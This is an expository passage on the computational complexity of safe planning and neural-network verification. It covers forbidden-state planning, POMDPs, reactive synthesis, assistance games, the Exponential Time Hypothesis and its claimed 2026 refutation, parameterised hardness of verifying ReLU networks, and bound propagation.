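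Their proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a planning instance that always has a plan. The first action must be either "claim satisfiable" or "claim unsatisfiable", and each blocks the other. After "claim satisfiable", the planner has to choose an assignment and check every clause. After "claim unsatisfiable", a binary counter runs through all the assignments, and the planner has to identify a false clause for each one before the counter can advance. Only the correct claim can lead to the goal, so the first action of a valid plan reveals whether the formula is satisfiable. An agent may therefore know that a plan exists and still have no efficient way to find its first step.

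### Turning forbidden states into preconditions

The rule "never be in the lab while holding coffee" applies to every state a plan passes through, but a program can translate it into ordinary preconditions on actions. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to do this. The first works out, for each action, what must be true beforehand for the rule to hold afterwards. The action that moves the robot into the lab gains the precondition that the robot isn't holding coffee. "Get coffee" needs no new precondition, because the robot can only do it in the coffee room. If the starting state already breaks the rule, there is no safe plan.

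The second method adds the rule itself as a precondition of every action, so a plan that breaks the rule gets stuck. A special final action checks the last state. Both methods also handle rules about order, such as asking for permission before opening a door, by adding facts that record what has happened so far. Mantenoglou and colleagues prove that their translations keep exactly the valid plans (apart from the extra final action) and take polynomial time if the rules nest quantifiers only to a fixed depth. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) describes a related translation that scales linearly with the number of rules, for a fixed set of action types and rules of bounded size.

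Planning with forbidden states is still PSPACE-complete. It is no easier than ordinary planning, which is the special case where no state is forbidden.

The way an instance describes its actions can affect the difficulty of planning more than the safety rules do. Engineers usually write actions as schemas with variables, such as "put block x on block y". In the experiments of Mantenoglou and colleagues, an older translator that writes out every combination of objects produced about 21,000 actions per problem on average, while the new methods kept 7 or 8 schemas. The number of actions a schema stands for can grow exponentially with its number of variables. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) note in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-hard when actions are written as schemas. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential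 memory, which is provably larger than PSPACE.

### Proving that no plan exists

An auditor can show that an agent can never reach a forbidden state by treating that state as the goal of a planning problem and proving that no plan reaches it. For an exact solver, this is as hard as showing that a plan exists, because the midpoint search ends with a correct answer in both cases.

As with neural networks, the evidence needed depends on the answer. A 50-step plan that reaches the forbidden state proves that the agent can reach it, but showing that no plan of at most 50 steps does so is a coNP problem. Simulation doesn't help much, because it can stop before the system reaches the forbidden state. If that state is "all switches on" in the 40-switch counter, a simulation that stops after a trillion steps finds nothing wrong, although the counter reaches the state about 100 billion steps later.

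A short proof of safety is sometimes an invariant, a property that holds at the start, remains true after every action and excludes the forbidden state. Once the office robot's actions have the extra preconditions, the rule about coffee is an invariant, which we can check by looking at each action once. Under the standard conjectures, however, some safe instances have no invariant of polynomial length.

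### Restrictions that make classical planning easier

Bylander found three kinds of instance with polynomial-time solvers:

- every precondition requires a fact to be true, and every action has only one effect
- actions have no preconditions
- each action has at most one precondition, and the number of goals has a fixed limit

The first kind is easy because true facts never block an action, so the planner can reorder any plan to make facts true first and false afterward. A slightly modified version of stacking blocks is of this kind, since the planner can unstack everything and then build the required towers from the bottom up.

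Loosening these restrictions can make planning intractable. If actions still have one effect but preconditions may also require facts to be false, planning is PSPACE-complete. Bäckström and Jonsson note that actions with one effect are often sufficient for controllers on board spacecraft, so limiting actions to one effect is realistic, but it doesn't make planning tractable on its own. Requiring a shortest plan also adds difficulty, and Bylander proved that finding one is NP-hard even when each action requires one fact to be true and makes one fact true.

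A safety rule can also turn an easy kind of instance into a hard one. If we remove the conditions in the 3-SAT reduction above that stop the planner from marking a variable both true and false, the planner can solve every instance by marking everything. Adding the rule "never mark a variable both true and false" is enough to make the problem NP-hard, because a safe plan then exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The rule can still be translated quickly into preconditions, but some of these require facts to be false, so the instance no longer fits Bylander's easy case.

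When each action has at most one precondition and one effect, planning is NP-hard, but whether it is in NP remains open after three decades. Bylander had speculated that planning with single effects would stay inside the polynomial hierarchy under any fixed limit on preconditions, but in 2014 Anders Jonsson and colleagues showed that it is PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions.

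For a limit of one, the problem would be in NP if the shortest plans always had polynomial length. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) used a satisfiability solver to find how long the shortest plan for such an instance can be. The maximum was 29 actions for five facts and 39 for six, well below the 63 needed to visit every state with six facts. For seven facts they found an instance that needs 50 actions but couldn't show that no other instance needs more. The slow growth supports the idea that plans stay short, but these cases are too small to settle it. They also asked the language model DeepSeek to complete a proof, but its argument relied on a claim that one of their four-fact examples contradicts.

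*Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) notes that many planning systems work well in practice despite the general hardness result. It cites Bylander's explanation that successful planners rely on domain-specific methods.

### Actions with random outcomes

In a Markov decision process (MDP), each action can have several outcomes with known probabilities, and the planner always sees which one occurred. Suppose a robot in a hallway must reach an office without falling down the stairs. The shortcut reaches the office with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a fall. The detour reaches the office with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the robot in the hallway.

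With one step left, the robot should take the shortcut, which succeeds with probability 0.9. With two steps left, the detour is better, because it succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. With three steps left, starting with the detour succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975.

This method works backwards from the last step and extends to any MDP. Let Vₜ(s) be the best probability of reaching the goal from state s within t steps while avoiding forbidden states. It is always 1 for goal states and 0 for forbidden ones, and V₀(s) = 0 for all the others. For these other states,

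Vₜ₊₁(s) = the maximum over actions a of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × Vₜ(s′).

Each round takes time proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. If there is no limit on the number of steps, linear programming finds the answer in polynomial time. Forbidden states add no difficulty, since the algorithm sets their values to 0.

All of this takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can be exponential in the length of the description, as with the office robot of Boutilier and colleagues. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk report in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that when states are described by facts, deciding whether some policy succeeds with high enough probability is EXPTIME-complete, so provably no exact algorithm solves it in polynomial time. With a polynomial limit on the number of steps, the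 problem is PSPACE-complete.

Plans are also harder to check when outcomes are random. In classical planning, one can check a short plan by working through it once. With random outcomes, the number of state sequences that a fixed plan can produce can grow exponentially with its length, and the plan's probability of success is a sum over all the sequences that reach the goal. Littman and colleagues prove that deciding whether this probability passes a threshold is complete for PP, a class that contains NP and captures the difficulty of counting solutions. Deciding whether any short plan passes the threshold is complete for NP^PP, in which an algorithm guesses a plan and then solves a PP problem to check it.

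### A planner that sees only part of the state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the planner receives observations that may not reveal the state. For example, a robot might not know whether a door is locked. The best action can then depend on everything the robot has observed so far. With two possible observations per step, there are 2⁴⁰ possible observation histories after 40 steps.

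Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is at most the number of states. This holds even when the input lists every state explicitly, although an ordinary MDP given in that form can be solved in polynomial time.

Their reduction shows why hidden information makes planning hard. It starts from the formula game of the first section, with the planner as the first player and coin flips in place of the second. Before the game, one clause is picked at random and hidden from the planner. The planner sees the value of every variable and wins if the hidden clause is true at the end. It could ignore the other clauses if it knew which one was picked, but since it doesn't, it wins with certainty only if its strategy makes every clause true for every result of the coin flips. The POMDP needs few states because each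 one records only the hidden clause, the current variable and whether the clause is already true.

Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem can become undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches the goal with probability above a given threshold. They also proved this for policies that must avoid a forbidden state with high enough probability, and for approximate versions. The planner's probabilities for the hidden states are real numbers, so they can encode computations of unlimited length, just as the coordinates of the looping network in the previous section can.

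The difficulty depends on what the planner has to guarantee. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, illustrate this with a planner that gets no useful observations and can either wait or commit. Suppose each wait has a one-half chance of making the system ready, after which it stays ready. Committing succeeds if the system is ready and fails permanently if it isn't. After k waits, committing succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The planner can get arbitrarily close to 1 by waiting longer, but no policy reaches 1.

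The entries below apply to reaching a goal with no limit on the number of steps. The last column applies to policies that can store only a fixed amount of information about the past.

| Guarantee | Any policy | Fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| One policy succeeds with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Policies exist with success probabilities as close to 1 as desired | Undecidable | NP-complete |
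| Some policy succeeds with at least a given probability below 1 | Undecidable | ∃ℝ-complete |

The first question is decidable because an algorithm only has to track which states are possible, not their exact probabilities, and there are finitely many sets of states. In the last row, the policy's unknown probabilities multiply along each path, which gives the same kind of polynomial equations as the uncertain weights in the previous section. Asadi and colleagues proved the NP-completeness result in the middle row. A designer who accepts a controller with little memory can therefore turn an undecidable problem into a decidable one, but may miss a better policy that needs more memory.

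### Several agents with separate observations

Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning for two cooperating agents is NEXPTIME-complete when each must act on its own observations, even if the states are listed explicitly and the number of steps is limited. The result holds even though the agents share a goal and can agree on their policies in advance. It implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve all such problems exactly.

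For ten steps with two possible observations per step, each agent's policy has to specify an action for each of 1,023 histories. A single agent in a POMDP has just as many histories, but the planner can work on them one at a time, because once the agent has seen one sequence of observations, what it would have done after a different sequence no longer matters. With two agents, the first doesn't know what the second has seen, so its best action after any history depends on what the second would do after each of the second's possible histories. The planner therefore has to choose both policies together. If the agents can share all their observations at every step without penalty, they can act as one, and the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP.

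### An environment that acts as an opponent

Some designers want a system to behave correctly whatever its environment does, even in unlikely cases. In reactive synthesis, the designer writes a specification in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A specification might require that every request eventually gets a response and that two machines never use the same tool at once. An algorithm then either constructs a controller that meets the specification for every sequence of inputs or reports that none exists.

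Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in doubly exponential time. The usual method first translates the specification into an automaton, a simple machine that checks whether the system meets the specification. For a specification of length n, this automaton can have about 2ⁿ states, and it may work by guessing what will happen later. A controller can't see the future, so the algorithm has to remove the guessing, which can raise the number of states to about 2^(2ⁿ). For n = 6, that is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion states.

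Synthesis takes much less computation if the controller only has to avoid forbidden states and the instance lists all states and moves. The algorithm starts with the set of forbidden states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can move into the set, and every state from which all of the controller's moves lead into it. When it can add no more, the controller can stay safe forever from any state outside the set. This takes time proportional to the number of moves. In reinforcement learning, researchers use the result to build a "shield", which blocks any action that would let the environment force a violation.

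If facts describe the states instead, even this problem is EXPTIME-complete. Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar showed in 2006 that a broader form of specification, "if the environment keeps doing certain things, the system will keep doing certain others", also takes only polynomial time in the number of states.

### When the machine must learn what a person wants

In all of these problems, the planner knows which states are goals and which are forbidden. An assistance game drops this assumption. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the model in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. Only the person knows the reward function, which specifies how good each outcome is, so the robot has to infer the function from the person's actions.

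Suppose a robot finds papers on the floor. Clearing them away is worth 10 if the user wants them gone and −40 if she needs them where they are. Leaving them is worth 0. The robot can also wait one step, which subtracts 1 from the total, and learn from her behaviour which is true. If the robot believes with probability 0.9 that she wants the papers gone, clearing them at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Waiting, then clearing them only if she wants them gone, has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. Clearing at once is better only when the probability exceeds 0.975.

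An assistance game resembles the NEXPTIME-complete problem for two agents in that the person and the robot have different information, but only the person has private information. She sees everything the robot sees, so she can work out what it believes about her reward function, and both can base their actions on that belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to reduce the game to a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the reward function.

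In the first version of this reduction, each action of the POMDP had to include a rule for what the person would do under every possible reward function. With 10 actions available to the person and 20 possible reward functions, there are 10²⁰ such rules. In 2018, Dhruv Malik and colleagues removed the need to search through them all. Since the person knows her own reward function, their algorithm can find her best action under each possible reward function separately. That takes 20 × 10 = 200 comparisons for each robot plan it considers.

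The reduction shows that an assistance game is no harder than the resulting POMDP, but that POMDP can still be very large. If a person's preferences consist of 40 independent yes-or-no choices, there are about 1.1 trillion possible reward functions. An exact solution also depends on a complete list of reward functions. If the list leaves out the possibility that the user needs her papers, the robot's optimal plan is to clear them away at once.

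## Running-time bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis

An engineer cannot tell from NP-hardness how long a solver will run. If P differs from NP, every exact solver for 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time on some formulas, but running times above polynomial vary widely. With n = 900 variables, a solver that takes 2^√n steps would need about a billion steps, which a laptop can finish in seconds, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 10²⁷¹.

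In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a more precise conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps. ETH rules out the 2^√n solver and every other subexponential solver, meaning one whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that the best possible running time for k-SAT, where each clause has up to k entries, approaches 2ⁿ as k grows.

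The main evidence for both conjectures was that decades of work had produced no faster algorithms. In 1999, Uwe Schöning analysed a method that starts from a random assignment and repeatedly flips a random variable in some false clause, restarting after 3n flips. It solves 3-SAT in about 1.33ⁿ steps, and later methods take about 1.3ⁿ. For k-SAT, Schöning's method takes about (2 − 2/k)ⁿ steps, which is 1.5ⁿ for k = 4 and 1.8ⁿ for k = 10. Researchers kept lowering the base, but the exponent stayed proportional to n, and the base still approached 2 as k grew. Ryan Williams of MIT, however, had long doubted ETH, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

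### A claimed refutation

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a subexponential algorithm for k-SAT, and Anthropic independently reported another the same month. If either algorithm is correct, ETH is false, and so is SETH, because SETH implies ETH.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's algorithm with a small example. The algorithm counts satisfying assignments, and the formula (p or q) and (q or r) has five. Counting would be easier if the clauses had no variable in common, because we could count each one's satisfying assignments separately and multiply. So we replace q in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)q + Tr, where T is a number we can choose. We then write each clause as an arithmetic expression that equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, multiply the two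 expressions and add up the results for all eight assignments. The total is 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second clause contains only r, and the total splits into 3 × 1 = 3. This value and the slope of −2 determine the line, which gives the original formula's count of 5 at T = 0. In a large formula the total is a polynomial of high degree, and the hard part is finding enough values of T at which the formula splits into small pieces.

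The claimed running time is 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), where the exponent is n divided by a factor that grows without limit, but very slowly. Dias and Lima worked out the constants for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. They found that the proof guarantees no improvement over trying every assignment until the variables and clauses together number more than 2 to the power of a billion. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large, so the result does not make solving formulas faster in practice.

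Both companies published versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Szeider confirmed that the theorem OpenAI checked correctly states the result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams agreed to lead an independent review, but wrote that their participation was not a certification. In December 2026, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described the refutations as claims. But a machine-checked proof of a correctly stated theorem is strong evidence, so ETH is now more likely to be false than true.

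Both algorithms take far more than polynomial time, so they leave P versus NP open. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. Leslie Valiant proposed this conjecture in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials, and proving it would not settle P versus NP. Anthropic stated in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked its proof, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

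### How a reduction carries a time bound

Suppose a reduction turns every 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into an instance of another problem, of size at most a constant times n + m. A subexponential solver for the other problem would then solve 3-SAT in 2^(o(n + m)) steps, where o(n + m) means any quantity that grows more slowly than n + m. This doesn't yet contradict ETH, because a formula can have far more clauses than variables. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane dealt with formulas that have many clauses through sparsification, which replaces a formula with a collection of formulas that each have at most a constant times n clauses. The original is satisfiable exactly when at least one of them is. ETH therefore also rules out solving 3-SAT in 2^(o(n + m)) steps.

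Soltanalian's network from the section on neural networks has four ReLU units per clause, so under ETH no exact verifier for networks with k units runs in 2^(o(k)) steps. Checking all 2ᵏ activation patterns is therefore optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. But ETH does not rule out a verifier that takes 2^(k/10) steps, which for 300 units is about a billion steps instead of 10⁹⁰.

The bound becomes weaker if the reduction makes instances grow. For example, planar 3-SAT allows only formulas that can be drawn in the plane without crossing lines. The standard reduction from 3-SAT adds clauses wherever lines cross, so a formula of size s can grow to size N = s². If s is 100, N is 10,000, and 2¹⁰⁰ steps is only 2^√N. In general, if the size grows to N = s^b, ETH rules out only running times of 2^(o(N^(1/b))). This weaker bound is tight for planar 3-SAT, because algorithms that take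 2^(O(√N)) steps exist.

These bounds need another basis if ETH is false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a 1990 conjecture by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The claimed algorithms don't violate it, because their exponents are smaller than n only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. As with ETH, reductions extend the hypothesis to other problems. For ReLU verification, it rules out running times such as 2^(k^0.99) but allows 2^(k/log k).

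A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would not automatically speed up every NP-complete problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems whose solutions must form a connected part of a network. The natural way to express this condition as a formula uses about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n cancels the saving from the faster 3-SAT algorithm.

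The Satisfiability Hypothesis has the same kind of support that ETH had, which is that no one has found a better algorithm. Researchers also announced refutations of two related conjectures in 2026. One was about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero (*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, 2026), and the other was about finding groups of mutually connected points (*Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^{5.97}) time and O(log n) space*, 2026). These refutations are a reason to be less confident in the remaining conjectures, although none of these results makes an NP-hard problem solvable in polynomial time.

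### Does a small number of inputs make verification easy?

Many controllers have only a few inputs, so a verifier might not need to check most of the 2ᵏ activation patterns. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches between active and inactive along a line in the plane. With 50 units, these lines divide the plane into at most 1,276 regions, so at most 1,276 of the roughly 10¹⁵ patterns can occur.

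A layer of n units divides a d-dimensional input space into at most about nᵈ regions. Within each region, the next layer's units receive linear functions of the input, so they can divide it into up to about nᵈ smaller regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) counts the output as a layer, so a network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden layers and at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. A verifier can list the regions and solve a linear program in each. This takes polynomial time for a fixed depth and number of inputs, but the exponent grows with both.

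Parameterised complexity theory asks whether we can remove a parameter such as d from the exponent. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in f(k) times a polynomial in the input size, where k is the parameter and f can be any function of k. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates this with two problems about points joined by lines:

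- Vertex cover asks for k points that together touch every line. Any untouched line needs one of its two endpoints, so an algorithm can try both and repeat, which creates at most 2ᵏ branches. For k = 10, that is 1,024 branches however many points there are.
- Clique asks for k points that are all joined to one another. The obvious method tries every set of k points. With 1,000 points and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets.

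Nobody has found an FPT algorithm for clique. The class W[1] contains the problems that reduce to clique when the new parameter depends only on the old one. FPT ≠ W[1] is the standard conjecture in parameterized complexity, much as P ≠ NP is in ordinary complexity. The higher classes W[2], W[3] and so on are based on the problem of whether setting exactly k inputs of a bounded-depth logical circuit to true can make its output true. The number in brackets is the largest number of gates with more than two inputs on any path through the circuit.

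Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ℓ-layer network ever has a positive output is W[ℓ−1]-hard when parameterized by the number of inputs d. This problem is a special case of searching for a violation, so under the standard conjecture, a small number of inputs does not make verification FPT. They also show that, under ETH, no algorithm runs in n^(o(d)) time for a fixed depth, so listing the regions is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent.

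Depth can make verification hard even with only one input. The two-unit network from the first section outputs x up to ½ and 1 − x beyond it. Doubling its output makes it fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretch it back to full length. Ten copies in a row use only 20 units but produce a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. Froese and colleagues prove that finding a positive output is NP-hard for networks with one input and unlimited depth. For a fixed number of inputs, ETH rules out solving the problem in n^(o(ℓ)) steps.

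### The reduction from multicoloured clique

For one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues reduce from multicoloured clique. Given points in k colours, some joined in pairs, this problem is to decide whether we can pick one point of each colour so that every two picked points are joined. The reduction has to keep the number of network inputs proportional to k. Soltanalian's reduction instead uses one input for every variable of the formula.

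A simple network that meets the requirement has one input per colour. Suppose each colour has at most 99 points, numbered from 1. Setting the red input to 7 means picking red point 7. For each colour, some of the hidden units lower the output for values such as 7.4 by subtracting a large multiple of the distance between the input and the nearest point's number.

Other units check whether two picked points are joined. For a red point and a blue point, they use the weighted sum red + 100 × blue, which is different for every pair. For example, red point 7 and blue point 42 give 4,207. If a line joins these two points, three ReLU units add a narrow spike of height 1 at 4,207. The network does the same for each of the remaining lines.

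When every input is the number of a point, the spikes sum to the number of joined pairs. With four colours there are six pairs, so the network subtracts 5 from the sum, and its output is positive exactly when all six pairs are joined. If the penalties are steep enough, rounding the inputs to the nearest points never lowers the output, so inputs between the points cannot create a false solution. A verifier that took n^(o(d)) steps would therefore find multicoloured cliques in n^(o(k)) steps, which is impossible if ETH holds.

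This argument can also be made without ETH. Molter describes Szeider's hypothesis that trying all kᵏ choices is essentially optimal for finding a clique with one point in each row of a k × k grid. The hypothesis rules out n^(o(k)) steps for clique, and the reduction extends that bound to verification. Brunner and colleagues note that the latest clique algorithm improves only the constant in the exponent, so it doesn't contradict the hypothesis. The weaker conjecture FPT ≠ W[1] would still rule out an FPT verifier.

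### Questions that do become easier

A network is injective if no two different inputs give the same output. For networks with one hidden layer and input dimension d, an algorithm can check this in time (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial, so the problem is FPT in d. For d = 5, the first factor is 6⁵ = 7,776, regardless of the network's width. Froese and colleagues show that with a second hidden layer, deciding whether two different inputs share an output is W[1]-hard in d, so under the standard conjecture the problem is no longer FPT.

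Some questions about a network's Lipschitz constant are also easier for input-convex networks, whose output never curves downward along any straight line through the input space. The constant is the largest possible change in the output per unit of change in the input, so a small one limits the effect of small disturbances. Computing it is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs in general, even with one hidden layer, but Froese and colleagues found efficient methods for input-convex networks.

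Convexity helps because the slope in any direction is greatest far out in that direction. A verifier can find that slope by running the network with its constants set to 0. If we measure an input change by adding the sizes of the changes in all coordinates, the verifier only has to check each coordinate in both directions, which is 10 checks for five inputs. If we instead use the largest change in any coordinate, as robustness tests often do, there are 2ᵈ directions to check for d inputs, or 32 for five, so this version is FPT but not necessarily polynomial.

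### Short plans

Plan length is a natural parameter for planning. An auditor might ask whether an agent with 40 possible actions can reach a forbidden state within 10 steps. Trying every sequence means checking 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, sequences, where the exponent in 40¹⁰ is the plan length.

In general, planning is not FPT in this parameter unless the standard conjecture fails. Suppose a robot must cover every room using at most k patrol routes, each of which covers several rooms. This is the set cover problem, which is W[2]-complete. The actions have no preconditions, so deciding whether a plan of any length exists is easy, and the hardness comes only from the limit on length.

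Christer Bäckström and colleagues showed in 2012 that finding a plan of at most k steps is W[2]-complete in general and W[1]-complete when every action has one effect. The problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if no two actions produce the same effect, because only one action can then supply each missing fact. Planning is also FPT if the parameter is the number of facts rather than k. With 20 facts, there are about a million states to search, however many actions the agent has.

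### An aircraft collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural networks take five inputs describing the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and score five possible instructions, such as a strong left turn. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, so its 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

The bound on regions is much smaller, at 50^(6 × 5) = 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Replacing 50⁵ with the exact number of regions that 50 units can create in five dimensions lowers the bound further, to about 2 × 10³⁸. A computer checking a billion regions per second would still need about 6 × 10²¹ years.

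Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified properties of these networks with Reluplex in 2017, partly because a verifier doesn't have to check the regions one by one. A specification usually restricts the inputs to a limited range, and bounds that are quick to compute can show that many units stay active or inactive throughout it. If 280 of the 300 units never switch, at most 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns remain, and the verifier can often rule out large groups of them at once. The region count is also only an upper limit, and a trained network may have far fewer.

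The lower bound from ETH is consistent with this success. It describes how the running time of a verifier that handles all networks must grow with the number of inputs, and it gives no minimum time for one network with five inputs. The networks in the proof encode clique problems, and we have no reason to expect a network trained to avoid collisions to contain a hard one. By the same reasoning, success with ACAS Xu is weak evidence that verifiers can handle a network with thousands of inputs.

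### What more compute buys

If a solver takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about 10 more variables in the same time, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the solver takes 1.3ⁿ steps, the faster computer can handle about 26 more. The table shows the effect for several running times, with an arbitrary starting size for each.

| Running time | Size before | Size with 1,000 times the compute |
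|---|---|---|
| n³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| n³⁰ | 50 | about 63 |
| 2^√n | 10,000 | about 12,090 |
| 1.3ⁿ | 100 | about 126 |
| 2ⁿ | 100 | about 110 |

The n³⁰ row is for listing the regions of a network with the same depth and number of inputs as ACAS Xu. The running time is polynomial in the width, but a thousandfold increase in compute would allow only 13 more units per layer.

A better algorithm can help much more than faster hardware. For 100 variables, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps and 1.3ⁿ is about 2.5 × 10¹¹, a reduction by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁸. The faster algorithm achieves this only by using the structure of 3-SAT formulas.

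Quantum computers could also speed up the search. In 1996, Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that searches N possibilities in about √N steps, so searching 2ⁿ possibilities takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if it can learn about the possibilities only by testing them. Searching the activation patterns of an ACAS Xu network would still take about 2¹⁵⁰ steps, or about 10⁴⁵.

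For 3-SAT with n variables, Grover's search takes about 1.41ⁿ steps, which is slower than the best ordinary algorithms at 1.3ⁿ. Combining Grover's technique with Schöning's method reduces this to about 1.15ⁿ. At that rate, a computer a thousand times faster could handle about 48 more variables in the same time.

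## Approximate answers and their hardness

Extra computing power adds only a few variables or units to what an exact solver can handle, so engineers often accept less than an exact answer. They can give up exactness in three ways:

- The verifier returns a bound on the true value. It might prove that an output never exceeds 1 when the true maximum is 0.5.
- The verifier settles some instances and returns "unknown" on the rest.
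- Tests support a claim that may be wrong with a stated probability, such as "at most one input in a thousand fails, at 95% confidence".

A loose bound often leads to an answer of "unknown", as it did for the two-unit network in the first section. Still, a bound holds for every allowed input, whereas testing can miss inputs that fail.

### Bounding a network layer by layer

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, one layer at a time. To find the largest possible weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input that has a positive weight and the lower limit of each input that has a negative weight. For the smallest sum, it uses the opposite limits. The ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

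Interval propagation gives loose limits because it treats units as if they were independent. For example, if two identical units are h₁ = h₂ = max(0, x), with x between −1 and 1, the output y = h₁ − h₂ is always 0. But each unit lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives an upper limit of 1, as if h₁ could be 1 while h₂ was 0. An online guide, *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*, notes that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

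The triangle relaxation keeps the connection between a unit and its input. Suppose a unit's weighted sum z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. The graph of h = max(0, z) is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The relaxation allows every point in the triangle with these corners:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These conditions are linear, so a linear program can find the largest output they allow in polynomial time. In the example, the last condition is h ≤ (x + 1)/2, so the output is at most (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x). This bound is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.5, half the error of the interval bound.

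Linear programs can be slow to solve for large networks, so many verifiers replace the two lower conditions with a single one, h ≥ αz, where α is between 0 and 1. They can then compute a bound by substitution alone. In the example this gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx. The bound is 1 if α is 0 or 1, which is no better than with intervals, but it falls to 0.5 if α is ½, because the terms in x cancel. Verifiers therefore search for values of α that give tight bounds.

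### Branch and bound

Splitting the example on the sign of x makes the bound exact. Both units output 0 if x ≤ 0 and output x if x ≥ 0, so their difference is always 0.

A unit is unstable if its weighted sum can be either positive or negative within the allowed inputs. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) measures a unit's relaxation error by the area between the true function and its linear bounds. For the triangle relaxation, this area is −lu/2, where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the weighted sum. Once we fix the sign of the weighted sum, the unit is linear and the error disappears.

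Branch and bound combines splitting with relaxation. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem. It stops if the bound proves the specification or if it finds an input that violates the specification. Otherwise, it picks an unstable unit, splits the problem into two cases and repeats the process on each. The method is complete because when no unstable units are left, the network is linear and a linear program gives an exact answer.

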